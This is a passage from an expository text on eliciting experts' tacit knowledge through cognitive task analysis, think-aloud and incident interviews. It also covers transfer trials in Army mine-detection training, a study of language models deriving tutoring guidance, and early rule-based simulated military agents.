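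In 2012 Richard Clark and co-authors compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe a complex task, and got a similar result. *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation* (Morozova, Martindale and Currie, 2017) reports that surgeons in that study who recalled the procedure freely left out almost 70 percent of the information a novice would need. Interviews based on cognitive task analysis captured more of the actions and decisions. The three results are not fully independent, because Clark and Sullivan worked on both the 2008 and 2012 studies. The samples were also small in the airway and colonoscopy studies, which each taped only three surgeons.

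The figures also depend on how the researchers made their lists. Sullivan and colleagues found no standard list of colonoscopy steps in the literature, so one analyst compiled theirs from interviews with the same three surgeons. Their percentages therefore compare what the surgeons said unprompted with what they could say under good questioning. Knowledge that none of the surgeons could put into words isn't on the list, so the real omission rate is probably higher.

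The study may also err in the other direction, by overstating how much surgeons leave out. The colonoscopy list includes noticing that the scope is having trouble getting past a bend in the colon, but a surgeon with an easy patient would have no reason to mention this. The researchers taped each surgeon only once and acknowledge that a harder case might have brought out more.

Some entries on the list name a decision without saying how to make it, much as the fire chief couldn't say when the tanks were cool enough. One entry is to determine how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. A surgeon gets credit for mentioning this, but a trainee who hears it still doesn't know how hard to push.

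### Why tactical work probably loses more

A fixed procedure is among the easiest kinds of expertise to explain. In the airway study, experts left out decisions more often than actions, and tactical judgment consists mostly of decisions. The 73 percent figure for decisions is rough because the list had only five, but the colonoscopy surgeons also left out between 57 and 75 percent of theirs. A procedure also helps experts remember, because each step leads to the next. A sergeant explaining how she chooses routes has no such sequence, and a cue that matters on one track may be absent from the next ten.

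It is also harder to agree on what a complete list would contain. In *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997), pairs of instructors in two fields rated training materials. The two firefighting instructors agreed on the accuracy of 88 percent of the learning objectives and the importance of 71 percent. The two electronic warfare instructors, whose field includes judging which of the signals a ship picks up are threats, agreed on the accuracy of 68 percent and the importance of 59 percent. They agreed on the importance of only 34 percent of the proposed changes to the training manual. The two had served on different types of ship, where the job can be very different. Anyone measuring omissions in that job would have to choose one instructor's list, and the result would depend on the choice.

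Manuals leave out much of what experienced people rely on. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., pilots would not be able to take off until after lunch. A computer with a camera could apply this rule, but the rule works only from that spot, and no official procedure would include it. Researchers who scored her against a reference list compiled from forecasting manuals would give her no credit for knowing it.

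### Thinking aloud

In the think-aloud method, researchers ask experts to talk while they work instead of asking them what they remember. *The Think Aloud Method* (van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg, 1994) is a practical guide that covers the method's use in building knowledge-based systems. Hoffman describes the usual procedure. The researcher gives the expert a problem and records her saying what she is thinking as she solves it. Someone transcribes the recording, and an analyst assigns each statement to a category, such as a goal, an observation or a hypothesis. Other analysts repeat the coding as a check, and they resolve any disagreements.

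How much experts say aloud depends on the problem they are given. A routine case may produce little talk, because an expert who recognizes it at once has little to say. Hoffman once recorded two interpreters of aerial photographs who had come across a difficult radar image, and they did a good deal of "detective work" out loud. Transcripts like this one are rich, but they mainly show how experts reason when they can't recognize the situation. That may be quite different from how they normally work, as with the crews at the pumping station fire.

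More is lost when the analyst turns the transcript into rules. Hoffman gives an example from an interview with the only expert in a complex US Air Force program for planning airlifts. The expert said that an airfield's parking space might limit how much cargo it could handle, or the reverse. The analyst's rule kept only the limit on parking. The interviewer then asked about an airfield with a single loader. The expert suggested spacing arrivals an hour apart, so that two wide-body aircraft would be less likely to need the loader at once, and said this would reduce the error but not remove it. The resulting rule was to change the interval between arrivals if the number of aircraft on the ground had to be restricted. It left out the hour, the loader and the expert's willingness to accept some error. The expert had put all of this into words, so it was not lost because the knowledge was tacit.

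Think-aloud recordings also take a long time to process. According to Hoffman, an experienced transcriber needs seven to ten hours for each hour of recording. Coding the transcripts also takes a long time, and checking the codes with other analysts takes even more. Speech recognition has since made the transcription much faster, but not the checking. Two research teams compared thinking aloud with other techniques, including interviews and sorting tasks, and both found that it took a lot of effort and yielded less information about a field's concepts. Hoffman ranks it among the least efficient ways to elicit knowledge when analysts code every statement, but still considers it useful for finding out how practitioners reason.

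Running commentary is also hard to collect in the field. A driver on soft ground or a medic talking to a casualty can't easily keep one up, especially at the moments engineers most want to hear about. Researchers can recreate the same decisions in a simulator, where a pause does no harm, but they lose whatever the simulator doesn't reproduce, such as the feel of the wheels beginning to slip.

### A shorter interview for the Navy

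The critical decision method, the incident interview used with fire commanders, takes practice to conduct well. In the 1990s the US Navy wanted a version that its course designers could learn quickly. Militello led the project, which produced applied cognitive task analysis. This method consists of three short interviews and a table for combining the results.

1. In the task diagram, the expert breaks a job into three to six steps and says which of them require difficult thinking. This usually takes 20 minutes or less.
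2. In the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for examples of particular kinds of skill, such as noticing what others miss, improvising, or knowing when the equipment is misleading. For each example, the expert describes the cues and strategies involved and explains why a novice would find it hard.
3. In the simulation interview, the expert works through a challenging scenario. The interviewer then goes over each major decision and asks what the expert would do, what she thinks is going on, which cues told her so, and what mistakes a novice might make. The scenario can be on paper. In the developers' experience, it needs to be difficult but doesn't need to be realistic.
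4. The interviewer combines the answers from several experts in a cognitive demands table, which lists the difficult parts of the job with the cues, strategies and common errors for each.

A knowledge audit with a fire commander about searching a building shows what the method can find. When the commander and a partner search for victims, they stop, hold their breath and listen. Novices find this hard because the fire and their own breathing equipment are noisy, and because they don't know what to listen for, such as crying or someone knocking things over. The commander also described an explosion in a row of offices. Novices learn to start at the source and work outward, but the commander would start where people were most likely to be.

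Both answers would be useful to someone designing a search robot. The first suggests that the robot should stop its motors from time to time and listen. Recordings of the commander's movements would show the pauses but not the reason for them, and a system trained to copy the movements might learn to stop without listening.

Militello and colleagues tested the method with 23 psychology graduate students who knew nothing about the fields they would study. Twelve interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed electronic warfare technicians. All attended a two-hour introduction to cognitive task analysis. About half then had six hours of training in the new interviews, while the rest planned their own. Each student led one interview, observed another, and wrote training materials based on both.

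The students trained in the method did well. Experts judged that only experienced people would be likely to know 95 percent of the information in the students' firefighting tables and 90 percent of that in their electronic warfare tables. The experts rated 92 percent of the firefighting learning objectives as accurate, but only 54 percent of those for electronic warfare. The researchers attributed much of this gap to terminology. In several cases the expert could tell what a student must have meant, but the wording was wrong.

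However, the students who planned their own interviews did about as well. The trained students were more confident, but the researchers were surprised to find few other differences. They point out that the groups were small and that students varied widely within each. The introduction had taught everyone how to fill in a cognitive demands table, so the untrained students may have used its headings as a list of questions. If so, an interviewer may gain most from knowing what a useful answer contains. The experiment can't confirm this, because every student attended the introduction.

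The developers also suspect that their shorter interviews produce more superficial information than the critical decision method does, but they had no way to measure the loss. According to Militello, other publications have cited their method more than 900 times, and researchers have used it to study, among others, drone pilots on search and rescue missions. This suggests that people find the method practical, but it is little evidence of how complete the results are.

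### Would another interviewer get the same answers?

Few studies directly compare methods of cognitive task analysis. Yates and Feldon (2011), in *Advancing the practice of cognitive task analysis*, found more than 100 such methods in the literature. They argue that researchers usually classify the methods by procedure rather than by results, which makes it hard to tell which one works best for a given purpose.

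Militello and colleagues tried to test whether different students using their method listed the same items, but gave up because the wording varied too much. One student might list "look of the smoke" and another "color and movement of smoke", and the raters had to guess whether these meant the same thing. The students' tables covered similar broad categories, such as assessing the situation, but an informal check suggested that most students had not listed identical demands. This was partly because each student heard only two experts, when the developers recommend three to five. Two engineering teams using the same method could therefore give their vehicles different cues to detect.

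The critical decision method has somewhat better evidence. Militello summarizes a 1998 review by Robert Hoffman and co-authors that cites studies in which people described an incident the same way three and five months after the first interview. In some studies, separate analysts also agreed on how to code the accounts. In another, independent nurses judged the findings of interviews with nurses to be accurate, useful and specific, and the interviews revealed expertise missing from existing training materials. People who give the same account months later are unlikely to be inventing a new story each time, but they may be repeating a mistaken one.

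In all these interviews, experts have trouble recalling incidents they prevented. Morozova and colleagues used the task diagram and the knowledge audit with four liver transplant surgeons. The surgeons sometimes struggled to give specific examples because they didn't remember the cases in which their expertise had prevented a complication. The sergeant may have the same problem. She remembers the evacuation in which a vehicle sank, but probably not most of the tracks she rejected, even though much of her skill may lie in those decisions.

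The simulation interview avoids this problem by supplying the incident. Morozova and colleagues prepared one but had to drop it for lack of time, and they note that it is hard to include enough detail to avoid purely hypothetical answers. An autonomous vehicle could help by recording every route the sergeant rejects, along with the map and camera images, so that an interviewer could ask her about those cases the same evening.

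### The dispute over verbal reports

In one experiment behind Nisbett and Wilson's case against verbal reports, shoppers said which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have influenced them.

In 1984 Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent published experiments on people learning to control a simulated system, such as a sugar factory whose output depended on the size of its workforce. With practice, people got better at controlling the system but no better at answering questions about it. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control, unless they also had to talk while they practiced. An interviewer who relied on the answers could have misjudged who was good at the task.

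Talking can also interfere with a perceptual skill. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber's face. Those who did were worse at picking him out of a set of photographs, an effect known as verbal overshadowing. A replication by many laboratories in 2014 confirmed the effect, though it was much weaker when people wrote the description right after the video and saw the photographs later. The effect may not extend to a sergeant's judgment of mud, but an interviewer can easily guard against it by having her sort photographs of tracks into passable and impassable before she describes them.

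Ericsson and Simon replied to this criticism by distinguishing between types of report. They held that people can say what they are currently attending to without much disturbance to their thinking. Putting an image into words slows them down but doesn't change the order of their thoughts. Explaining a choice is different, because it requires thinking that would not otherwise have happened. Reports from memory can be accurate if the task was short and the question follows immediately. They argued that in many of the experiments that critics cited, researchers asked people about things they had never attended to, asked too late, or asked for causes. The shoppers may have had no thoughts to report about the position of the stockings.

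Later evidence supports the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining. In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 comparisons between people who spoke while doing a task and people who did it in silence. Thinking aloud had practically no effect on accuracy, though people took longer. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than those who stayed silent. That is good for learners, but it means explaining changes the process the researcher wants to observe.

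For the sergeant, this suggests ranking an engineer's questions roughly as follows.

| Question | What she has to do | How to treat the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "What are you looking at?" (while she drives) | Say what has her attention | As a good record, though an incomplete one |
| "What did you notice before you braked?" (just afterward) | Recall a recent thought | As fairly reliable |
| "Why did you brake?" | Work out a cause | As a hypothesis to test |
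| "How do you usually judge soft ground?" | Generalize from many occasions | As a starting point for better questions |

Ericsson and Simon defend the accuracy of some reports, but not their completeness. They agree with the other side that people can't report an influence they never attended to, and many tacit cues are probably of this kind. So even an honest, well-timed account from the sergeant could leave out the sheen on the mud that made her brake.

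### Replaying the incident on video

Researchers can reduce the burden on memory by showing operators what they saw. The Australian psychologists Mary Omodei, Jim McLennan and Alexander Wearing developed a method for doing this and used it with fire commanders. The commander wears a small head-mounted camera during an incident or exercise and watches the recording soon afterward. The researcher asks the commander to relive the events and say what comes to mind, and leaves more pointed questions until later. The recording shows the events from the commander's own position, rather than showing the commander from outside as an ordinary video would.

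The replay shows the order and timing of events, so the commander no longer has to reconstruct them, but he still has to reconstruct his reasons. If he knows how the fire ended, he may notice a crack in the wall in the replay and believe that he noticed it at the time. A head-mounted camera also shows where his head was pointing but not exactly where he was looking, and it doesn't record heat or smell.

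This method also gives engineers labeled examples. If the commander says "that smoke is wrong" at a particular moment in the video, the comment labels the image. Engineers can learn what to look for from a commander's memory of smoke from two years ago, but they have no images to go with it.

### Language models as interviewers

All these methods take a lot of an interviewer's time. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on their analysis of colonoscopy, and cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise. This raises the question of whether a language model could do some of the work.

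*Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026), a proposal from the energy industry, describes a system for preserving the knowledge of engineers who are about to retire. Experts would take part in structured interviews of 60 to 90 minutes and think aloud while working on real or simulated problems. Software would transcribe the recordings, and a language model would extract facts, decision criteria, signs of trouble and lessons learned. The model would not conduct the interviews. After the expert had approved each item, colleagues could ask questions of a chatbot that cites the items it uses. Cervera reports no results yet. The proposal's figure of more than 85 percent accuracy is a target, based partly on how similar systems have performed on other material.

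Even if the system met that target, it could still miss most of what the surgeons in the airway study left out, because accuracy here means only that the chatbot's answers match what the expert knows, and the collection can still have large gaps. The expert's approval wouldn't help much, because people find it easier to correct a wrong statement than to notice a missing one. The system would also give more confidence to items that appear in several documents. That is sensible for facts, but it would give the forecaster's rule about the tenth floor a low score because nobody else had written it down.

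Researchers could adapt the airway study to test a model as an interviewer. They would let experts describe a procedure unaided, assign a human or a model to ask the follow-up questions, and count how many more steps each obtains. They should also count false additions, because a model could suggest plausible cues from the manuals and a tired or polite expert might agree to them. An engineer would want to know whether the expert or the model first mentioned each cue that ends up in a vehicle's training data.

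## Teaching the elicited expertise to other people

Researchers can't count what experts leave out without a complete list of what the job requires, and tactical work seldom has one. A transfer trial doesn't need such a list. Researchers teach novices what they elicited from the experts, then test whether the novices do the job better than a comparison group. If they do, the first conversion, from the expert's knowledge to a record, preserved something useful, even if researchers can't tell which part of the record helped.

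To test the sergeant's cues for soft ground, researchers might teach them to half of a group of forty new drivers, then count how many vehicles each half gets stuck. Both halves should spend the same amount of time driving, because people improve with practice alone. The sergeant's explanations don't have to be right. If she avoids tracks with a certain sheen but gives a mistaken reason, drivers who copy her will still stay out of the mud.

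A failed trial is harder to interpret, because either the elicitation or the teaching could be at fault. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) points out that an expert who coaches a novice needs an accurate idea of what the novice understands, which is not always obvious.

### Two experts and a metal detector

In the best-documented transfer trials, soldiers learned to find landmines. Staszewski (2002), in *Mine detection expertise and training based on expert skill*, explains that modern mines often have plastic bodies and only tiny metal parts, but the US Army's handheld detector, the AN/PSS-12, responds only to metal. In Army tests in 1991, soldiers using it found nearly all the high-metal mines but only 3 percent of the dummies representing the M14, a small plastic antipersonnel mine.

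A few people did far better with the same equipment. The Army put James Staszewski, a cognitive psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, in touch with Floyd Rockwell, a Vietnam veteran who cleared mines for a humanitarian group. Staszewski tested Rockwell and a protégé on mines buried at Fort A. P. Hill in Virginia, and the two found more than 90 percent of both the high-metal and the low-metal mines. These results qualified them as experts, whereas most of the fire commanders in the interview studies had qualified by rank or reputation.

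Minkel's *Swept Up in Land Mines* describes how Staszewski filmed the two men at work, recording the position of the detector head, its clicks and what the men said as they thought out loud. Army instructions recommended sweeping the head over the ground at three feet per second, but the experts moved it at about one foot per second, in overlapping sweeps. As well as listening for clicks, they built up a mental image of the buried object's outline. Staszewski calls this "prospecting for familiar spatial patterns".

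Training for a later detector, the AN/PSS-14, breaks this skill into steps. *Optimization of Army-Navy/Portable Special Search (AN/PSS)-14 Operator Training* (Schweitzer, Davis and colleagues, 2006) explains that when the operator hears a tone, she moves the detector head around the spot to find where the tone starts and stops. Trainees mark these edges with poker chips, and with practice they learn to picture the outline without them. The operator then compares this outline, called a footprint, with those of mines she has encountered before. A nearby nail can distort the footprint and make the mine's center harder to find.

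Interviews alone would probably have missed much of this. An expert might say that he goes slowly, but he is unlikely to know that he goes a third as fast as the manual recommends. Schweitzer and colleagues consider it extremely difficult, if not impossible, for trainers to judge a trainee's sweep accurately by eye, and the training program uses cameras to track the height and speed of the detector head. An operator recalling his own movements would do little better. But film could not have shown the mental images, so Staszewski also needed the men's commentary, matched to the sounds they were hearing and where they were holding the detector.

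*Information processing analysis of human land mine detection skill* (Staszewski, 1999) presented a first model of what the two experts knew and did. The researchers then used another round of filming to check and refine the model second by second.

### From the model to a training course

Staszewski, in *Cognitive Models of Human Expertise and their Scientific and Practical Value*, calls models of this kind blueprints for training. He cites earlier laboratory studies in which such models helped people learn a skill faster, including one on telling the sex of day-old chicks. For the mine course, the model determined what to teach and how to organize it. Soldiers practiced on simulated mines, which were hockey pucks with small metal parts inside, and got immediate feedback. The training aids cost less than $7,000 in total.

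Staszewski and Alan Davison of the Army Research Laboratory tested the course in three studies in the fall of 1999. The first involved 20 combat engineers who had just completed the Army's standard training. In a pretest they found 57 percent of the simulated mines, but only 40 percent of the low-metal ones and 16 percent of the M14s. One group then received 12 to 15 hours of the new training per soldier. Afterward it found 94 percent of all the mines, and its detection rate for M14s was more than six times that of the control group. (Staszewski also writes that the trained group's overall rate was three times the control group's. That is hard to reconcile with the pretest, unless the control group had become much worse.)

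In the second study, some of the trained soldiers did about as well wearing body armor. The third study used real mines with disabled firing mechanisms, buried under a gravel road where soldiers could not easily see which ground they had already covered. The eight trained soldiers who were available found 97 percent of the mines, including every M14, and each found at least 90 percent. This is good evidence that their skill extended beyond hockey pucks to real mines.

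In the first study, the trained group got many extra hours of practice as well as the experts' techniques, so the study can't show how much each contributed. Later, much shorter courses help separate the two. In August 2001, 11 noncommissioned officers had three to four hours of practice at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Their improvement was similar but smaller, especially on the mines with the least metal. Heavy rain, which can impair the detector, may have contributed to the difference.

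The next month, Army instructors at Fort Polk gave other soldiers a class of only 20 to 30 minutes and a few minutes of practice each. The soldiers searched the lanes once before the class with the old technique and once after it with the new one.

| Mine | Found with the old technique | Found with the new technique |
|---|---|---|
| M14 (low metal) | 17% | 75% |
| PMA-3 (low metal) | 35% | 87% |
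| VS-2.2 (low metal) | 29% | 85% |
| M16 (high metal) | 72% | 94% |
| M15 (high metal) | 75% | 94% |

This trial had no control group, and soldiers may have remembered some locations from the first search. The instructors also recorded about a sixth fewer attempts after the class than before it, so some soldiers may not have been retested. Even so, memory and a few minutes of practice seem unlikely to explain most of the rise from 17 to 75 percent. The officer in charge said the class had no time to cover pattern recognition in much detail. If so, most of the gain must have come from how soldiers moved the detector, which is the easiest part of the experts' skill to describe once someone has measured it.

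In February 2002 the Army's engineer school decided to replace its existing mine detection training with the new program.

### What soldiers forgot, and what they never learned

The AN/PSS-14 adds ground-penetrating radar to the metal detector. A nail and a small mine may both set off the metal detector, but the radar should respond only to the mine, so an operator who uses it properly can tell them apart. Staszewski adapted the training for this detector too.

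Soldiers lost some of the skill when they did not use it. In a 2003 evaluation in Afghanistan, operators who had not used the detector for a month or more found 73.6 percent of mines. After a refresher course, they found 98.6 percent.

Hancock (2006), in *Decay in AN/PSS-14 Operator Skill at 30, 60, & 90 Days*, measured this loss under more controlled conditions. He recruited 56 young men, mostly through schools, colleges and the National Guard, and trained them for a week. Each then searched a lane containing nine simulated mines and 30 pieces of metal clutter, and searched it again one, two or three months later. The results below are for the 48 men left after some dropped out and Hancock excluded four with very low scores.

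| Time without practice | Men | Mines found after training | Mines found on the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 | 94% | 88% |
| 60 days | 19 | 98% | 84% |
| 90 days | 14 | 91% | 83% |

The overall decline is clear, but the groups are too small to show that it was steeper after longer gaps. The figures may understate the loss because the men had half an hour of refresher training before the retest, and instructors corrected any mistakes they made starting the detector.

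The men forgot some parts of the skill more than others. They passed over about as few mines as before without noticing them, so their sweep had held up. But they became much worse at marking the center of a mine, and these errors rose from 0.29 to 1.06 per man. Finding the center depends on tracing the footprint, which is hardest for small low-metal mines, whose metal signal may extend only an inch or two, especially with clutter beside them. On the retest the men found only about two-thirds of the small low-metal mines near clutter.

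The trainees never really learned to recognize clutter. Even at the end of training, they typically labeled about 80 percent of the clutter they found as mines, though they did much better with nails and wire than with tacks or spent cartridges. This hardly affected their detection scores, because calling everything a mine is a safe way to avoid missing one. But the false alarms would seriously delay a vehicle that had to stop for every scrap of metal, or a unit trying to cross the ground before dark.

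Hancock lists three possible explanations: the course may have taught the wrong radar technique, the men may have failed to carry it out, or the detector may be unable to tell some kinds of clutter from mines. The third is unlikely, because an expert from the manufacturer searched two cluttered lanes at the same site, found all 78 buried objects, and correctly identified all 18 mines and 59 of the 60 pieces of clutter. He knew how to use the detector's signals to tell mines from clutter, but the course did not pass that knowledge on.

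This doesn't show that the researchers had failed to elicit the expertise, because the course had drifted from its original design. Schweitzer and colleagues followed 18 soldiers through an earlier version of the course. Instructors had merged the separate footprint drills into general searching, and soldiers spent more time on lunch, breaks and waiting than on searching the lanes. Instructors also sometimes took over the detector and placed the marker themselves, and the mine still counted toward the trainee's score. Schweitzer and colleagues recommended changes, but the training Hancock had to use did not include many of them.

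### Comparing choices with a panel of experts

Trainers can check whether a trainee has found a buried mine, but many tactical decisions have no objectively correct answer, so trainers may use experts' choices as the standard. ShadowBox, a training method devised by Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in New York City's fire department, does this without needing an expert present.

*The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes a method in which trainees read a difficult scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank a few options, such as actions to take, goals to prioritize or cues to watch, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and note what the experts saw that they had missed. When the experts disagree, trainees may also see a minority view.

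Hintze tested the method on 29 recently promoted fire lieutenants. On the last of four scenarios, the 14 who had seen the experts' answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the experts, and the 15 who had not seen them scored 73.6. He did not adjust for the groups' starting scores.

Klein and Borders then tried it with the military, in a research program to help troops deal with civilians without making enemies of them. Researchers had interviewed 41 police officers and military personnel, most of them known for being good at this. They found that these people treated each encounter as a chance to build trust, while looking after their own safety and the mission. The four scenarios were designed to teach this outlook. In one, Marines had accidentally fired into a peaceful crowd and injured three children.

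The first trial had 59 Marines, though the two groups described add up to 60. The trained group, who saw the experts' answers, agreed with the panel's top choice 46 percent of the time on the first scenario and 59 percent on the fourth. Marines who worked through the same scenarios without seeing the answers agreed 44 percent of the time on the fourth. Klein and Borders report that the trained group did 28 percent better than this group, but that figure fits the trained group's improvement over time. The gap between the two groups was about 34 percent. In percentage points, the improvement was about 13 and the gap about 15. Eight of the 29 trained Marines moved further from the experts.

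In the second trial, 30 young Army officers worked through the scenarios on tablets. They took 47 minutes on average, compared with three hours for the Marines. Their agreement rose from 48 to 58 percent, but ten of the 30 got worse, and the trial had no control group.

These results show that people can quickly pick up some of a panel's preferences without a teacher. It isn't clear whether this makes them better at dealing with civilians. Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know how agreement with the experts translates into performance on the job. Choosing from a list is also easier than thinking of the options, because the list prompts the trainee.

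The choice of panel also matters. Klein and Borders started with eight experts but excluded five whose answers did not fit the trust-building approach. There was a case for excluding them, because they had extensive combat experience but little experience of cooperating with civilians. But the remaining three were bound to agree with the approach the researchers wanted to teach. Marines who moved toward the panel's rankings were adopting one view of the job, and many had learned a different one from their superiors. An engineer who trained a system on those rankings would also be choosing whose judgment to copy.

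### When a language model writes the guidance

A more recent paper, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026), tested guidance based on what experts said against guidance based on what they did. The experts were mathematics tutors responding to children's mistakes. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and turned the results into a three-step framework: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 320 short conversations, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert, and asked it to describe how the experts were thinking.

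They then gave the guidance to people who had never tutored mathematics. Each person replied to five mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and caring they were. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote replies using the same kinds of guidance, and these were also scored for how human they sounded. The table shows how far the novices fell short of the experts and how much each kind of guidance raised GPT-4o's own score.

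| Guidance | Novices | Novices' gap to experts | Gain in the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 | – |
| Framework from expert interviews | 87 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Written by the model without any conversations | 85 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Written from the conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Written from the conversations, with no limit | 91 | −0.09 | 0.72 |

Novices with the last kind of guidance scored about as well as the experts and significantly better than all the other novice groups. The model also did better with that guidance than with the experts' framework. Cho and colleagues conclude that a language model can use experts' behavior to recover tacit knowledge that the experts could not put into words.

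Compared with the framework from the interviews, the model's guidance made novices' replies more caring, but its effect on usefulness was not statistically significant. The guidance told tutors to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60 percent of the replies from novices who received it opened with something like "Good try". The framework listed encouragement as only one of ten possible strategies, and was more a list of categories for classifying replies than a set of instructions. Experts can tell a novice to be encouraging, so a clearer write-up of the same interviews might have closed much of the gap.

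The scores are also a doubtful measure of expertise. With the best guidance, the model wrote replies that scored 0.68 points higher than the expert teachers' replies, which implies that the experts had scored hardly better than the model with no guidance. General tips on correcting students, taken from a college website, raised the model's overall score about as much as the guidance drawn from the experts, although the experts' guidance produced more useful replies. Cho and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scoring against eight experienced human tutors, who agreed well with it on which replies were caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less well on which were useful (0.54). Nobody measured whether any child learned more.

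The results held up when other models did the scoring, and when two newer Anthropic models did the whole job. An older, weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, wrote guidance that worked less well than the experts' framework. The approach therefore depends on the model's ability, and current models might do better than those in the experiment.

Moving from tutoring to tactical work would still be a large step. A tutoring conversation contains almost everything the tutor could see, and the expert's whole response is a sentence or two of text. The novices also had no time pressure. A log of the sergeant's route choices would show that she rejected the track by the stream, but a model would have no information about the mud unless the log included pictures of the ground. The experiment does suggest that an interview study could easily add a step in which a model proposes rules from records of what experts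 did and the experts then criticize those rules.

### What the human learner adds

A successful transfer trial shows that the record is good enough for a person, who adds background knowledge of their own. A soldier who learns to sweep slowly does not need to be told to lift the detector over a rock. A Marine who reads that the experts were trying to build trust can work out what that might mean in a village she has never seen. The novice tutors already knew how to praise a child. A route planner has none of this background, so guidance that works for a new driver may contain nothing the planner can use. A language model can supply some of it, since GPT-4o could follow the advice to acknowledge a student's effort, but this background doesn't enable it to detect soft ground.

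Teaching also relies on the learner perceiving roughly what the expert perceives. A trainer can play the detector's tone for an M14 mine and say "that one" because the trainee hears the same tone. Mine detection is unusually easy for a machine in this respect, because the detector already produces a signal that a computer can receive as well as a person can. The sergeant judges a wet track by eye, without such an instrument. If she tells a new driver to watch for a certain sheen, he can look where she points, but the vehicle's camera may not record it.

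People also learn from practice during training. Staszewski's model could be used to tell soldiers to look for footprints, but they learned to recognize the footprints by searching for buried targets and finding out each time whether they were right. So the soldiers developed some of the experts' skill through their own practice, guided by the experts' techniques. A transfer trial counts all of this learning as an effect of the elicited knowledge.

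Engineers can program the speed, height and overlap of the sweep directly into a mine-hunting robot, which will not lose them after 30 days. Staszewski reports that Herman Herman, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, had begun field tests of an autonomous platform that used the experts' techniques, though he gives no results. But to recognize footprints, a robot would need many recorded signals labeled with what lay underneath. The training lanes could provide these signals, since the researchers had mapped the position of every simulated mine and almost every piece of clutter. The same lanes could then test whether the robot had learned to tell mines from clutter, which few of Hancock's trainees could do reliably.

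## Simulated pilots, tanks and drivers

Armed forces tried to put tactical judgment into machines long before they had autonomous vehicles, because a trainee in a simulator needs allies and opponents. People can play these parts, but experienced players are expensive and hard to schedule. In the 1990s, US military agencies paid researchers to replace these players with software. Some researchers wrote rules based on interviews with experts. Others recorded experts using a simulator and tried to train software on the recordings. Unlike the soldiers who learned to find mines, these programs had no common sense to fill the gaps, so they lacked anything the designers failed to capture.

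### The knowledge-engineering bottleneck

*Knowledge Acquisition in Support of Artificial Intelligence* (Kleiner and Carey, 1996) describes a project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to simulate the commanders of Army companies. Army manuals list the tasks that each type of unit must perform and the standards it must meet, but they leave out how commanders think. The project team therefore wrote a module for each task, listing the decisions involved, the information they require and the orders that should result. The team also wrote up an example mission from planning to completion, to show how a decision about one task affects the others.

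The programmers still came back with questions, and the ones they shared were mostly about the most complex behavior, such as how a commander thinks up possible courses of action. The experts responded with a tutorial in which the programmers devised courses of action themselves. The lack of flowcharts caused some concern, but Kleiner and Carey report that the programmers then implemented the process with significant success. The programmers seem to have picked up some of the skill through practice, much as the soldiers in the mine detection courses did, and written their rules from their own understanding.

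To find errors, the project adapted the tests the Army uses for real companies. Evaluators could vary the mission, enemy strength, available troops, terrain and time. They planned for the simulated commanders to progress from a rudimentary level to an "apprentice" level and then to full competence. Such a test can reveal a missing rule only if it includes a situation that calls for that rule.

All this work must be repeated for each new vehicle or tactic. In *Automating the CGF Model Development and Refinement Process by Observing Expert Behavior*, Gonzalez, Georgiopoulos and colleagues call this the "model generation bottleneck" (CGF stands for computer-generated forces). It is an example of what expert-system engineers call the knowledge-engineering bottleneck, where getting knowledge out of experts and into a program takes far longer than running the program.

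The process also loses information. Abbott, Basilico and colleagues (2010) write in *Trainable Automated Forces* that some of the expert's intent disappears at each stage as knowledge passes from the expert to a knowledge engineer, a software engineer and a tester. Newer tools shorten this process by letting experts enter rules themselves. But an expert at a desk is not doing the task, so nothing triggers the recognition that normally guides her. Abbott and colleagues argue that the resulting model captures what she thinks a person should do, which may differ from what she does.

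### Pilots made of rules

With enough work, designers could build capable simulated operators from hand-written rules. TacAir-Soar, a program that flies simulated military aircraft, is the best-known example. Its designers interviewed experts in flight tactics, analyzed the missions themselves, and wrote more than 5,000 if-then rules. The rules belong to a hierarchy of goals. To patrol a location, for instance, the program takes off, flies to a position, then flies a set distance away from it and back, and each of these goals has rules for when to begin and when to stop. According to *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*, the program could fly most of the missions that the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft, and could coordinate with people and other simulated forces.

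Pilots are a favorable case for this approach because they learn much of their job as explicit procedures. The simulator also gave TacAir-Soar its altitude, heading and range as numbers, whereas the fire commanders had to interpret smoke, heat and sound.

It is hard to tell how much interviewing such a program requires. Norling (2008), in *What Should the Agent Know?*, complains that reports on simulated people, including TacAir-Soar, focus on successes and give little information about how designers built the models. Norling's own account is more useful because it describes where the interviews fell short. Norling set out to simulate expert players of Quake 2, a shooting game in which players move through a building, collect equipment and fight each other. Norling watched three volunteers play, interviewed them using applied cognitive task analysis and the critical decision method, and built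 models of two of them.

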